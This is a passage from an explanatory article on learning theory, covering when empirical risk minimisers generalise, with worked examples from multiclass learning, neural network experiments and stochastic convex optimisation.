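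The second objection is that risk is only one "observable", a term from physics for a quantity one can measure. Two models with the same risk may differ in other measurable ways, such as the size of their weights, and a theory of neural networks would need several such quantities. The third concerns worst-case bounds. Uniform convergence has to cover even hypotheses that training would never produce, and for a class as rich as a large neural network the resulting bounds usually say nothing. (The post also links uniform convergence to the largest difference between two functions at any single input. That is a different worst case: in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory the maximum is over hypotheses, and each hypothesis's error is still an average over inputs.)

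Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, replied that ERM is a solution to a mathematical problem, PAC learning, rather than a framework for learning, and can be faulted only for failing to solve that problem. Pathak cites Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem as a step towards solving the one of interest. Modelling the whole distribution of x and y is more general than predicting y, so a learner may do it if it helps, but the definition of the problem shouldn't require it. A deterministic predictor still takes probability into account, because the best guess for a biased coin is always the likelier side.

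That answer is good for 0–1 loss, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the coin lands heads 51% or 99% of the time. That person can use log loss or squared loss instead, and minimising either on a sample is still ERM. Squared loss also relies on normal noise less than it appears to, since the mean is the best prediction under squared loss even for the skewed train delays. The first objection therefore seems to be more about choosing a loss carelessly than about ERM.

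Pathak and Hoogland disagreed less about worst cases than the post's title suggests. Pathak called the insistence on the worst-case distribution PAC learning's main shortcoming, and accepted that neural networks seem to work where PAC learning provably can't and that the field therefore needs a better definition of learning. Hoogland later called the post outdated and too provocative, and agreed with Pathak's whole reply, singling out the remark that one could reasonably call PAC learning "somewhat confused".

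Pathak and Hoogland still disagreed about what should replace VC theory. In an exchange collected in *All of Vinayak Pathak's Comments + Replies*, Pathak says that VC theory is "famously bad at explaining modern ML", but sees an advantage in the VC dimension depending only on the hypothesis class. Hoogland prefers singular learning theory, whose complexity measures also depend on the true distribution, which the learner does not know. Hoogland regards that dependence as a strength, because the same network can fit random labels perfectly and also generalise well from natural data, and a measure of the class alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

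### Knowledge that the loss leaves out

Pathak's defence is less effective against an older criticism. Minka (2000) argues in *Empirical Risk Minimization is an incomplete inductive principle* that ERM uses the loss function but not sampling distributions, and so covers only "half of the story".

Suppose buses come exactly every θ minutes, where θ is unknown, and a passenger who arrives at random times has recorded 100 waits. Under squared loss, the best single number for predicting future waits is θ/2. ERM returns the average of the recorded waits. If θ is 20, this average typically misses the best prediction of 10 minutes by about 0.58 minutes. But waits are uniformly distributed between 0 and θ, so the longest wait can be used to estimate θ more precisely than the average can. Increasing the longest wait by 1% and halving it gives a prediction that typically misses by only 0.10 minutes.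 The loss and the hypothesis class are the same in both cases, and the improvement comes entirely from knowing how the data arise.

Relying on assumptions about the sampling distribution is dangerous when they are wrong. If one bus breaks down and the longest wait is 60 minutes, the second method predicts about 30 minutes, while the average rises by only about half a minute. Guarantees for ERM can hold for every distribution because ERM ignores the sampling distribution.

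Minka adds that ERM is equivalent to Bayesian decision theory with a particular prior. A Bayesian holds beliefs about the data distribution, updates them on the sample, and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. If the updated belief is that the next example will be one of the m already seen, each with probability 1/m, the expected loss of h is exactly L_S(h), so the Bayesian chooses an empirical risk minimiser. Taken literally, this belief is strange for men's heights and weights, since it rules out meeting a man unlike those in the sample. ERM can still predict well for new men because it is restricted to the hypothesis class, and the knowledge missing from the belief has to come from that restriction.

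## Does it matter which minimiser is returned?

In binary classification it hardly matters, at least for guarantees that have to hold for every distribution. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2014), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, set the known bounds side by side. For a class of VC dimension d in the realisable case, any learner needs at least about (d + ln(1/δ))/r examples to guarantee a risk below r, and every ERM succeeds with about (d·ln(1/r) + ln(1/δ))/r, both up to constants. So the worst way of breaking ties costs a factor of order ln(1/r), which is 4.6 for a target of 1%. (A vote among several minimisers can remove this factor.)

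On a particular distribution, one minimiser can still do much better than another. If a population has no men of medium build, an ERM that returns the smallest rectangle consistent with the sample never errs, while one that returns the largest does. With enough data, even the largest rectangle becomes accurate. But when there are more than two labels, plenty of data may not make every minimiser accurate.

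### Labels that name sets

Let the inputs be 1,000 towns. Each hypothesis f_A corresponds to a set A of towns. It labels every town in A with the complete list A, and every other town with a star:

f_A(x) = A if x is in A, and ∗ otherwise.

One example from inside A reveals the whole rule, because its label is the list, so ERMs can differ only when every label in the sample is a star. Daniely and colleagues compare two ERMs in this case. The good ERM returns the rule for the empty set, which predicts a star everywhere. The bad ERM returns the rule for the set of all towns *not* in the sample. That rule also has zero training error, because it gives each sampled town a star, but it predicts a long list for every town outside the sample.

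Suppose A is empty and all towns are equally likely. After 500 draws, about 61% of the towns are still unseen. The bad ERM is wrong on all of them, while the good ERM is never wrong.

The good ERM needs very little data. It makes mistakes only if the true set A is not empty and the sample has missed it completely. If A has probability at least r, then m draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − r)^m ≤ e^(−rm), so

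m = ln(1/δ)/r

examples are enough. For r = δ = 0.05 that is 60 towns, however many towns there are. The bad ERM needs a sample that grows with the domain, of order (|X| + ln(1/δ))/r, where |X| is the number of towns. Its hardest case is a lopsided distribution. Let one town have 90% of the probability and the other 999 share the remaining 10%. To get its risk below 5%, the bad ERM must see at least half of the rare towns, and since only one draw in ten lands on a rare town, this takes about 6,900 examples.

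Now let there be infinitely many towns. The good ERM still needs 60 examples, but no sample size is enough for the bad one. Whatever m is, a distribution spread evenly over 100m towns leaves it wrong at least 99% of the time. So one ERM learns this class and another does not. (On any single distribution over a countable set of towns, the bad ERM's risk does fall to zero eventually. What it lacks is a sample size that works for all of them.)

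Two generalisations of the VC dimension explain the gap. Both equal the VC dimension when there are only two labels.

- The *graph dimension* is the largest number of points with the following property. There is a reference labelling of the points such that, for every subset of them, some hypothesis agrees with the reference on exactly that subset. On the other points the hypothesis may give any label that differs from the reference.
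- The *Natarajan dimension* is the largest number of points for which one can fix two different labels per point and find, in the class, every way of choosing one of the two at each point.

With 1,000 towns the graph dimension is 1,000, because f_B disagrees with the reference that predicts a star for every town on exactly the towns in B. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no two towns can be shattered. At least one of the two labels fixed for the first town is a list, and only one hypothesis predicts that list. That hypothesis gives the second town a single label, so no hypothesis combines the list with the second town's other label.

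Daniely and colleagues prove that, for every class with a Natarajan dimension of at least 2, some ERM needs a sample proportional to the graph dimension. Every learner needs a sample at least proportional to the Natarajan dimension. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension, or about 47 times for 1,000 labels. A gap as wide as the one between the two ERMs above therefore requires an enormous number of labels, such as the 2^1000 + 1 in the example with 1,000 towns.

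The bad ERM's mistake was to predict, for every new town, a label that no example had carried. An ERM that predicts only labels from its sample avoids this, and in the realisable case its risk is at most of order (n·ln m + ln(1/δ))/m, where n is the Natarajan dimension. Daniely and colleagues also offer a looser principle, that a good ERM can return only a few hypotheses for any given true hypothesis. If the truth is f_A, their good ERM can return only f_A or the empty-set rule, whereas the bad one may return almost any hypothesis when A is empty. They also show that in *symmetric* classes, which stay the same when labels are swapped, any ERM does about as well as the Natarajan dimension allows.

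Their conjecture that every class has at least one good ERM turned out to be false. In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) keep only the rules whose set contains exactly half of the towns, which removes the empty-set rule from the class. Suppose A is a random set of 500 towns out of 1,000, and examples come only from the 500 towns outside it, so every label is a star. A learner that always predicts a star has zero risk, but this rule is outside the class. A proper learner must choose a set of 500 towns, and its risk is low only if nearly all of them are in A. After 100 examples it has ruled out about 91 towns. If it picks 500 from the remaining 909, about 225 of them lie outside A, and its risk is 45%.

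In general, proper learners for this class need on the order of (|X| + ln(1/δ))/r examples, while the best improper learner needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/r. With infinitely many towns, only improper learners can learn the corresponding class, so every minimiser fails. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also show that, for the linear classifiers practitioners use on problems with many labels, some ERMs need more data than the best learner by a factor that depends on the number of labels.

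### Networks with room for bad minimisers

An image classifier with one output unit per label belongs to a symmetric class, since swapping two output units gives another network of the same kind. Odd tie-breaking among labels is therefore less of a worry for neural networks than the richness of the class, which means that some minimisers must do very badly on new data.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this richness in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training standard image networks on randomly shuffled labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, the networks reached zero training error, although no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. They also reached zero when random pixels replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images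 in 1,000 categories, training error on shuffled labels was very low. Yet networks of the same design, trained on the correct labels, were among the best image classifiers of their time.

A network that can fit any labelling has bad minimisers. Suppose a sample contains 25,000 correctly labelled images, and another 25,000 images outside the sample are given wrong labels. If some setting of the weights fits all 50,000, it has zero training error on the sample but misclassifies every one of the other images. Uniform convergence therefore can't hold at this sample size, and no guarantee can cover all minimisers. Zhang and colleagues also found that weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, the usual ways of restraining a network, do not adequately explain why trained networks generalise.

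Minimisers that generalise badly can be found in practice. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) describes how to reach zero training error quickly by setting all the inner weights at random and solving a system of linear equations for the last layer. The resulting network overfits badly. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. It also reaches zero training error on the same architecture, but the network it produces generalises well.

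### Double descent and benign overfitting

Linear regression shows the same effects in a form simple enough to calculate. Suppose there are 100 examples, and y depends on 20 features, each equally important, plus noise of variance 0.1. The features are independent standard normal variables, and the part of y that they explain has variance 1. The learner uses p features, starting with the 20 that matter, and minimises squared loss. When several settings of the weights fit the sample exactly, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the *minimum-norm* solution. The expected squared error on new cases is:

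| Features used (p) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 1.1 |
| 98 | 9.9 |
| 102 | 10.1 |
| 110 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 0.64 |

The error falls, rises to a peak near p = 100, and falls again. Mikhail Belkin and co-workers named this pattern *double descent* in 2019 and reported it in neural networks as well as simpler models. At p = 100, only one setting of the weights fits the sample exactly, and reproducing all the noise usually takes huge weights. Beyond 100, infinitely many settings fit exactly, and the weights in the smallest of them shrink as p grows. In this example, the error never falls back to 0.13 during the second descent. In neural networks, though, larger models often do better than any smaller one.

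The second descent depends on which minimiser the learner returns. At p = 150, a 50-dimensional space of weight changes leaves every training prediction unchanged. Moving the weights a distance of 10 within this space keeps the training error at zero but raises the expected error from 0.64 to about 100.

*Benign overfitting* is a stronger effect, in which a predictor fits noisy labels exactly but still performs close to the best possible. Peter Bartlett and co-workers introduced the term in work on linear regression published in 2020. For example, suppose y equals one useful feature of variance 1 plus noise of variance 1, and we add 10,000 faint, irrelevant features whose variances sum to 1. With 100 examples, the minimum-norm solution reproduces every noisy label, yet its expected squared error on new cases is only about 2% above the minimum, compared with 1% for a regression on the useful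 feature alone. The fit spreads the noise over 10,000 tiny weights, whose effects mostly cancel on a new case. With 200 faint features instead of 10,000, the noise is spread over fewer weights, and the error is about twice the minimum.

### Does training favour good minimisers?

If a rich class contains both good and bad minimisers, and trained networks turn out to be good, then perhaps training favours the good ones. Such a preference among minimisers, when it is not part of the loss, is called *implicit bias*.

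The mechanism is fully understood for linear regression. If gradient descent on squared loss starts with all weights at zero, the weights are always a weighted sum of training inputs, because each step adds multiples of those inputs. Among the exact fits, only the minimum-norm solution has that form. (Any other exact fit equals this solution plus a nonzero vector at right angles to every training input, which increases the norm.) So if gradient descent reaches zero training error, it has found the minimum-norm solution, without any penalty on large weights.

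In linear classification with logistic loss, gradient descent tends to the rule with the largest *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. For networks, *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) reviews evidence of a bias towards large margins, small norms and weight matrices of low rank. It also lists a rival explanation, that the architecture itself favours simple functions, so that most networks with zero training error generalise well.

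Several findings suggest that the training method alone does not explain why networks generalise. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one network with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients. The results differed somewhat, but all 13 generalised far better than a linear model. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites theoretical and empirical cases in which implicit bias did not improve generalisation. Gradient training can even lead to bad minimisers for a time, as in *grokking*, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and freezes in a disordered state, with the optimiser trapping the network in a minimum that doesn't generalise.

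### Or are most minimisers good?

Alternatively, bad minimisers may be so rare that a learner is unlikely to find one, even if its training method does not favour good ones. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Rethinking Generalisation*, argue that classical theory is too strict in requiring every minimiser to be good, and that it is enough for the vast majority to be good if the learner has no bias towards the rest.

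They model this by assuming a distribution of risks across the class before any data arrive. Each new example then removes more of the bad hypotheses than of the good. If the risks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters a and b, the average risk of the survivors, the hypotheses with no mistakes on m examples, is

a / (a + b + m).

With a = 100 and b = 11, the average hypothesis is wrong 90% of the time, the same as random guessing among ten labels. The average survivor has a risk of 9% after 1,000 examples and 1% after 10,000. The number of hypotheses does not appear in the formula. If the labels are shuffled, every hypothesis, including every survivor, has a risk of about 90%, which fits what Zhang and colleagues saw.

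The formula's weakness is its assumed distribution of risk across hypotheses. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett worked out this distribution for Boolean functions and for the perceptron (a linear classifier), but nobody knows how many hypotheses have low risk for deep networks. The formula also ignores correlations between hypotheses.

A second argument reaches a similar conclusion through the finite-class guarantee. Consider *guess and check*, a learner that draws all of a network's weights at random, over and over, until it gets a network with zero training error. Suppose each draw has probability p of computing the true function. In the realisable case, guess and check stops when it reaches the true function, if not before, so it typically makes no more than about 1/p draws. As Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, it is in effect choosing from a finite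 class of about 1/p hypotheses. Putting this into the earlier bound ln(|H|/δ)/m gives a risk of roughly

ln(1/(pδ)) / m.

If p is one in a million, 1,000 examples bring this to about 2% with δ = 0.05, however many weights the network has. (Such bounds are close relatives of PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to probability distributions over hypotheses.)

The remaining question is why p would be more than negligible. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give an answer for ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a small network, w units wide, computes the true function, and the learner uses a large one, W units wide. The large network can compute the same function with w of its units in each layer, as long as the connections from the spare units into those w units are close to zero. The connections among the spare units can take any value.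 With w = 10 and W = 1,000, only about 10,000 of the million weights in each layer have to be near particular values. The small network therefore corresponds to a large region of the large network's weight space.

From this they prove that a network drawn uniformly from all those with zero training error has a risk of at most order w·k·W·D/m, up to logarithms, where k and D are the depths of the small and large networks. Earlier proofs of this kind required weights from a discrete set. For w = 10, k = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, which is far below the ten million weights in the large network, but the bound is still informative only with more than 300,000 examples. If a share c of the labels is corrupt, the bound remains of order W·c even with plenty of data, so for W = 1,000 it is informative only if c is well under 0.1%. The theorem shows that uniform random choice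 can generalise in a huge class, but the accuracy it guarantees is far below that of actual networks.

Other theory suggests that the answer depends on the network's width and depth. For matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of deep learning, guess and check provably gets worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

### Drawing networks at random

Guess and check, which draws networks at random and keeps those with zero training error, also allows a direct comparison with trained networks. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, made this comparison with small training samples and found that the guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They proposed what is now known as the *volume hypothesis*: among networks with low training error, those that generalise well fill a much larger part of the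 weight space than those that don't.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between SGD and random sampling to SGD's starting weights. They trained on 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens and used each method to collect 2,000 networks with zero training error. The randomly drawn networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. SGD averaged 83.6% when its starting weights were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as in the original experiment, but 96.3% with the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice.

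The large starting weights harm SGD because they produce large outputs. Once the network classifies all 16 images correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradient almost vanishes, and training stops while the boundary is still close to some of the images. Random draws don't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change which label the network predicts. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already had zero training error. In almost all cases, further training improved their performance on new images, so SGD led to better minimisers than the ones it started from.

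They then varied the architecture. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under random drawing, which suggests that the improvement comes from the training method. Deeper networks did worse under random drawing and the same or worse under SGD, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the decline. These results are all for tiny samples. Random drawing becomes infeasible with larger ones, since a random labelling matches 32 binary labels only about once in four billion tries.

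Methods from statistical physics can estimate how common good minimisers are without relying on random draws to find them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied one such method to networks with up to a million parameters on four tasks. At low training loss, the typical network usually generalised as well as or better than those SGD found. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one case it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

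In one experiment random minimisers did far worse than trained ones, and in another they did as well or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that sample size was the reason, and tested sizes in between. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite, and estimated how many had each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It favours combinations it has so far estimated to be rare, and raises its estimate for a combination at every visit. When it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to correct up to a common factor. Almost all networks with zero training error had nearly the same test accuracy.

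These are the test accuracies for the smallest of their three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing):

| Dataset | Training images | Typical zero-error network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
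| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead over the typical minimiser fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the gap narrows as data accumulate.

It is less clear that the typical minimiser catches up when errors are compared as ratios rather than in percentage points. On MNIST, it made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With 600 images, the typical minimiser was still between 5 and 13.5 percentage points behind gradient descent in all three architectures. The claim that it would overtake gradient descent with more data is an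 extrapolation. It did overtake in Yang and colleagues' networks, but those also differed in their tasks and in having continuous weights.

The evidence on width also conflicts. Peleg and Hein found no benefit from width in randomly drawn networks, while Pakman and colleagues generally found one. All of these experiments used networks much smaller than those in current use, so it remains open how much of the larger networks' success is due to training and how much to architecture.

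A learner that keeps many networks can get them by repeated training or by random selection from the zero-error set. Both kinds of network have the same empirical risk, but on the small samples tested by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues, those from repeated training are individually much more accurate.

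## Can every minimiser fail on a problem that can be learned?

With infinitely many towns, every minimiser fails on the class of rules that name exactly half of them, but so does every other proper learner. It would be more surprising if some proper learner succeeded where every minimiser failed. This can't happen in binary classification, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that it does happen in another well-studied family of problems, where a minimiser can fail even when it is unique.

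### Stochastic convex optimisation

In *stochastic convex optimisation*, a hypothesis is a point h in d-dimensional space, no further than 1 from the origin. (From here on, d is the number of coordinates, not the VC dimension.) Each example assigns a loss to every h. The loss must be convex, so the loss at the midpoint between two hypotheses is at most the average of their losses. Moving h by some distance must also change the loss by at most that distance. The aim is still a low average loss on new examples.

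Since the losses are convex, a failure of ERM here can't be blamed on a program that got stuck in a local minimum.

For many familiar methods that fit this description, every minimiser does well given enough data. Their loss depends on h only through a weighted sum of the inputs, as in linear classification with hinge loss, so uniform convergence holds however large d is. Minimisers can fail with some other convex losses.

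### A measurement that nobody recorded

Suppose a clinic wants a typical patient profile, a list of deviations from normal on d measurements. Each patient's record contains each measurement with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The loss of a profile h on a patient is the distance between h and the patient's values, counting only the recorded measurements. For simplicity, let every patient be exactly normal, so every recorded value is 0. The best profile is then all zeros, with a risk of 0.

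A given measurement is missing from all m records with probability 2^(−m). With ten patients, that is 1 in 1,024. If there are more than 1,024 measurements, the probability that at least one is missing from every record is above 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If measurement j is missing from every record, the profile with a 1 for j and zeros elsewhere has an empirical risk of 0, so it is a minimiser. But half of all new patients will have measurement j on record, and the profile's loss on each of them is 1, so its true risk is 1/2.

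The same thing happens at any sample size m if d exceeds 2^m. With infinitely many measurements, some are almost certain to be missing from any finite sample.

So far this resembles the good and bad ERMs for labels that name sets, because the all-zeros profile is also a minimiser and a learner could simply prefer it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove that way out by adding a small term to every loss:

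0.01 · Σ 2^(−i) (hᵢ − 1)², summed over all coordinates i.

This term pulls every coordinate very weakly towards 1. It also makes the empirical risk strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimiser. If nobody recorded a measurement, the data have no effect on its coordinate, and this term alone determines that coordinate.

With infinitely many coordinates, the unique minimiser has high risk at every sample size. If h could lie anywhere, the minimiser would set each unrecorded coordinate to 1, putting it at distance 1 or more from the origin. Since h has to stay within distance 1, the actual minimiser lies at distance exactly 1. Its loss on a new patient is at least the square root of the sum of hᵢ² over the recorded measurements. That sum is between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large as the sum itself. Each measurement is on record half the time, so the sum averages 1/2. The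 minimiser therefore has a risk of at least 1/2, while the all-zeros profile has a risk of 0.01.

### What a small penalty does

The problem is nevertheless learnable, and by a proper learner. Instead of L_S(h), the learner minimises

L_S(h) + (λ/2)‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖ is the distance of h from the origin and λ is a small positive number. Take m = 10,000 and λ = 0.028. On the hundredth coordinate, the pull towards 1 has a weight of less than 10^(−32), against 0.014 for the pull towards 0, so if nobody recorded that measurement the learner sets it to practically 0.

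The penalty also works when the right answer is not 0, because it matters only for coordinates that the data barely constrain. Suppose every patient has a 1 on the first measurement. About half the records include that measurement, so the empirical risk rises with a slope of about 1/2 as the first coordinate moves away from 1. The penalty's slope is at most 0.028, so the learner keeps the coordinate at 1.

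The general argument is about stability. Suppose that replacing one of the m examples moves the penalised minimiser by a distance D. The penalty's curvature makes the old objective at least λD²/2 higher at the new point than at the old one. But swapping a single example can't favour the new point over the old by more than 2D/m. So λD²/2 ≤ 2D/m, which gives

D ≤ 4/(λm),

and the loss on any case whatever changes by at most 4/(λm).

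Stability limits overfitting because a training example and a new example differ only in that one of them was in the sample. Swap the two, and the learner's average loss on a training example becomes its average loss on a new one. The expected gap between true and empirical risk is therefore just the average effect of a swap, here at most 4/(λm). The penalty itself raises the empirical risk by at most λ/2 on average above L*. Adding the two gives

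expected excess risk ≤ λ/2 + 4/(λm),

which is smallest at λ = √(8/m), where it equals √(8/m), or about 2.8/√m. For 10,000 examples that is 0.028, and d appears nowhere in it.

This bounds an average over samples. To get a guarantee for a single sample, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used Markov's inequality, which gives a much looser bound. Their bound for the penalised learner is about 4/√(δm), or 0.18 for 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). They suspected that the dependence on 1/δ could become logarithmic. For losses that already have curvature λ, later work achieved this with an extra factor of ln m. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed that factor, which leaves an excess risk of at most order ln(1/δ)/(λm).

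The penalty has to be curved. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, shows that ERM can still fail with another standard penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, because a linear term in the loss can cancel its constant slope.

The learner also has to minimise the penalised objective quite precisely. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical accuracy from optimisation accuracy, and in the clinic example a small optimisation error can leave a large true risk. In the version without the weak pull towards 1, setting an unrecorded coordinate to t raises the penalised objective by only λt²/2 but the true risk by t/2. With λ = 0.028, a program that stops within 0.001 of the minimum could return t = 0.27, which gives a true risk of 0.13. To keep that risk below 0.01, the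 program must get within about 0.000006 of the minimum.

### Stability without uniform convergence

Uniform convergence fails here even with the penalty. The profile with a 1 on an unrecorded measurement has an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of 1/2, and the penalty adds the same amount to both, so the uniform deviation α never falls below 1/2, however large the sample. Looking only at hypotheses close to the best one does not help, since a profile with a small value t on that measurement still has a gap of t/2 between the two risks. The usual account of regularisation, that it confines the learner to a small region (such as rules with small weights) where uniform convergence holds, therefore does not apply here.

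Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on ‖h‖ doesn't work either. If all patients are normal, the limit has to shrink towards 0 to exclude bad profiles. If they all have a 1 on the first measurement, the limit has to approach 1 to include the good profile, so no limit chosen in advance suits both cases.

These examples are consistent with Vapnik's theorem that ERM's success is equivalent to uniform convergence, because the theorem uses a strict notion of success. The lowest empirical risk must still converge to the correct value after removing all hypotheses whose risk is below any given threshold. Vapnik adopted this requirement to exclude trivial problems, in which one hypothesis beats all the others on every example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it also excludes penalised convex problems, which are not trivial.

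Their theorem separates learnable problems from unlearnable ones, which uniform convergence doesn't do. It states that a problem is learnable if and only if it has an *asymptotic ERM* that is also stable. An asymptotic ERM is looser than an ERM, because its empirical risk only has to get arbitrarily close to the minimum, on average, as the sample grows. The penalised learner is one, because its empirical risk is never more than λ/2 above the minimum, and λ shrinks as m grows.

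One direction follows from the swapping argument, since the excess risk is at most the instability plus the distance from the empirical minimum. Both terms are needed, because a rule that always returns the same hypothesis is perfectly stable but learns nothing from the data.

The proof of the other direction starts with any rule that learns the problem and runs it on only √m of the m examples. Replacing an unused example doesn't change the output, so the new rule is stable on average over the choice of example. It also comes close to the lowest empirical risk, because the original rule works for every distribution, including the one that draws examples at random from the sample. Under that distribution, the true risk equals the empirical risk L_S.

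The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't give a practical method. With 10,000 examples, its bound on the distance from the empirical minimum depends on how well the original rule does with ten. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a single algorithm that learns every learnable problem by searching over all possible learning rules for one that is stable and close to ERM, but they call it completely infeasible. They left open whether any well-known application of machine learning is learnable without uniform convergence.

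### How many coordinates does it take?

For this failure to occur with m patients, the clinic needs more than 2^m measurements. If there are d measurements, m only has to exceed log₂ d by a little for every measurement to appear in some record. Thirty patients are nearly always enough for a million measurements, so the failure would matter little in practice.

Feldman showed that the dependence on d can be far worse. His construction replaces the coordinates with at least 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart, and each example penalises a random half of them. The hypothesis at distance 1 from the origin along one of these directions has a loss of 1 if the example penalises that direction and 1/2 if it doesn't, while the origin always has a loss of 1/2. If m is at most d/6, then with probability above 1/2 there is a direction that no example in the sample penalises. The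 hypothesis at distance 1 along that direction is a minimiser, with an empirical risk of 1/2 and a true risk of 3/4. With 6,000 dimensions, the probability that such a minimiser exists is still above 1/2 after 1,000 examples.

More generally, Feldman proved that some minimisers need on the order of d/r examples to reach excess risk r, and that uniform convergence needs d/r². He could not tell which of the two rates was right for the worst minimiser. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, settled this by proving that d/r + 1/r² examples are enough for every minimiser, up to a logarithm. For a million coordinates and a target of r = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are:

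| Requirement | Order of examples | d = 1,000,000, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/r² | 10 billion |
| Every minimiser succeeds | d/r + 1/r² | 100 million |
| The penalised learner succeeds | 1/r² | 10,000 |

The saving between the first two rows arises because a small gap between two probabilities takes fewer samples to detect when both are near zero. Telling a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that does so 51% of the time takes on the order of 1/0.01² tosses, but telling 1% from 2% takes only about 1/0.01. Carmon and colleagues compare each hypothesis with the best one and subtract the linear part of the difference in loss. Convexity guarantees that the remainder is never negative on any example. A hypothesis with excess risk r then behaves like the coin that rarely lands heads, and it can look good on the sample only with probability e^(−rm), up to a constant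 in the exponent. The linear part still needs on the order of 1/r² examples, but that number doesn't grow with d.

Bad minimisers matter because a commonly used algorithm can do as badly as the worst of them. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, shows this for ordinary gradient descent with a standard step size. Gradient descent can avoid the problem by taking about m² much smaller steps, which makes it stable. Stochastic gradient descent also avoids it.

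### When the only minimiser is bad

In Feldman's construction, the origin is always a good minimiser. He asked whether the only minimiser could be a bad one when the sample size is proportional to d. Burla and Livni (2026) show that it can in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every sample size m, they construct a problem with d = 6m coordinates in which the minimiser is unique and, with probability at least 1/2, has an excess risk above a fixed constant. The penalised learner still succeeds on this problem.

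The bad direction depends on the sample, so a fixed tie-breaking term can't specify it in advance. Burla and Livni solve this by splitting each hypothesis into two parts. There are 2m possible examples, all equally likely, so a sample of m misses at least half of them. Each example pulls the first part of the hypothesis differently. These pulls cancel over the whole population but not over a sample, so the first part of the minimiser encodes which examples were drawn. A convex term linking the two parts then lowers the loss if the second part moves towards the one direction that every missing example penalises and no drawn example does. As a result, the minimiser overfits the sample.

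The empirical risk in this problem has curvature λ of only order m^(−3/2), so the stability bound 4/(λm) is of order √m and guarantees nothing. The bound is useful for ERM only if λ is well above 1/m.

The failure extends to approximate minimisers. Every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within ε of the minimum also has an excess risk above a fixed constant, for a tolerance

ε = c·m^(−3/2),

where c doesn't depend on m. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example with a unique minimiser, by contrast, some approximate minimisers do well even when the tolerance is exponentially small. The constants in the new proof are minute, with c below 10^(−8) and the guaranteed excess risk below 0.0001. What matters is that this excess risk doesn't shrink as the sample grows, whereas the penalised learner's does.

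Gradient descent must therefore overfit on this problem once the step size times the number of steps reaches the order of m^(3/2), because it is then within the tolerance. For 10,000 examples, that product is a million, up to constants. The stable version of gradient descent stops when the product is about √m, or 100.

Burla and Livni present their result as a test of the volume hypothesis in a setting simple enough for proofs. If a typical hypothesis with low empirical risk were good in every convex problem, guess and check would work in all of them. On their problem it fails at any tolerance up to c·m^(−3/2), because no hypothesis within that tolerance is good. They add that this is one specially built problem and doesn't show that typical minimisers are bad in most convex problems, let alone in neural networks.

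### Good and bad members of the near-optimal set

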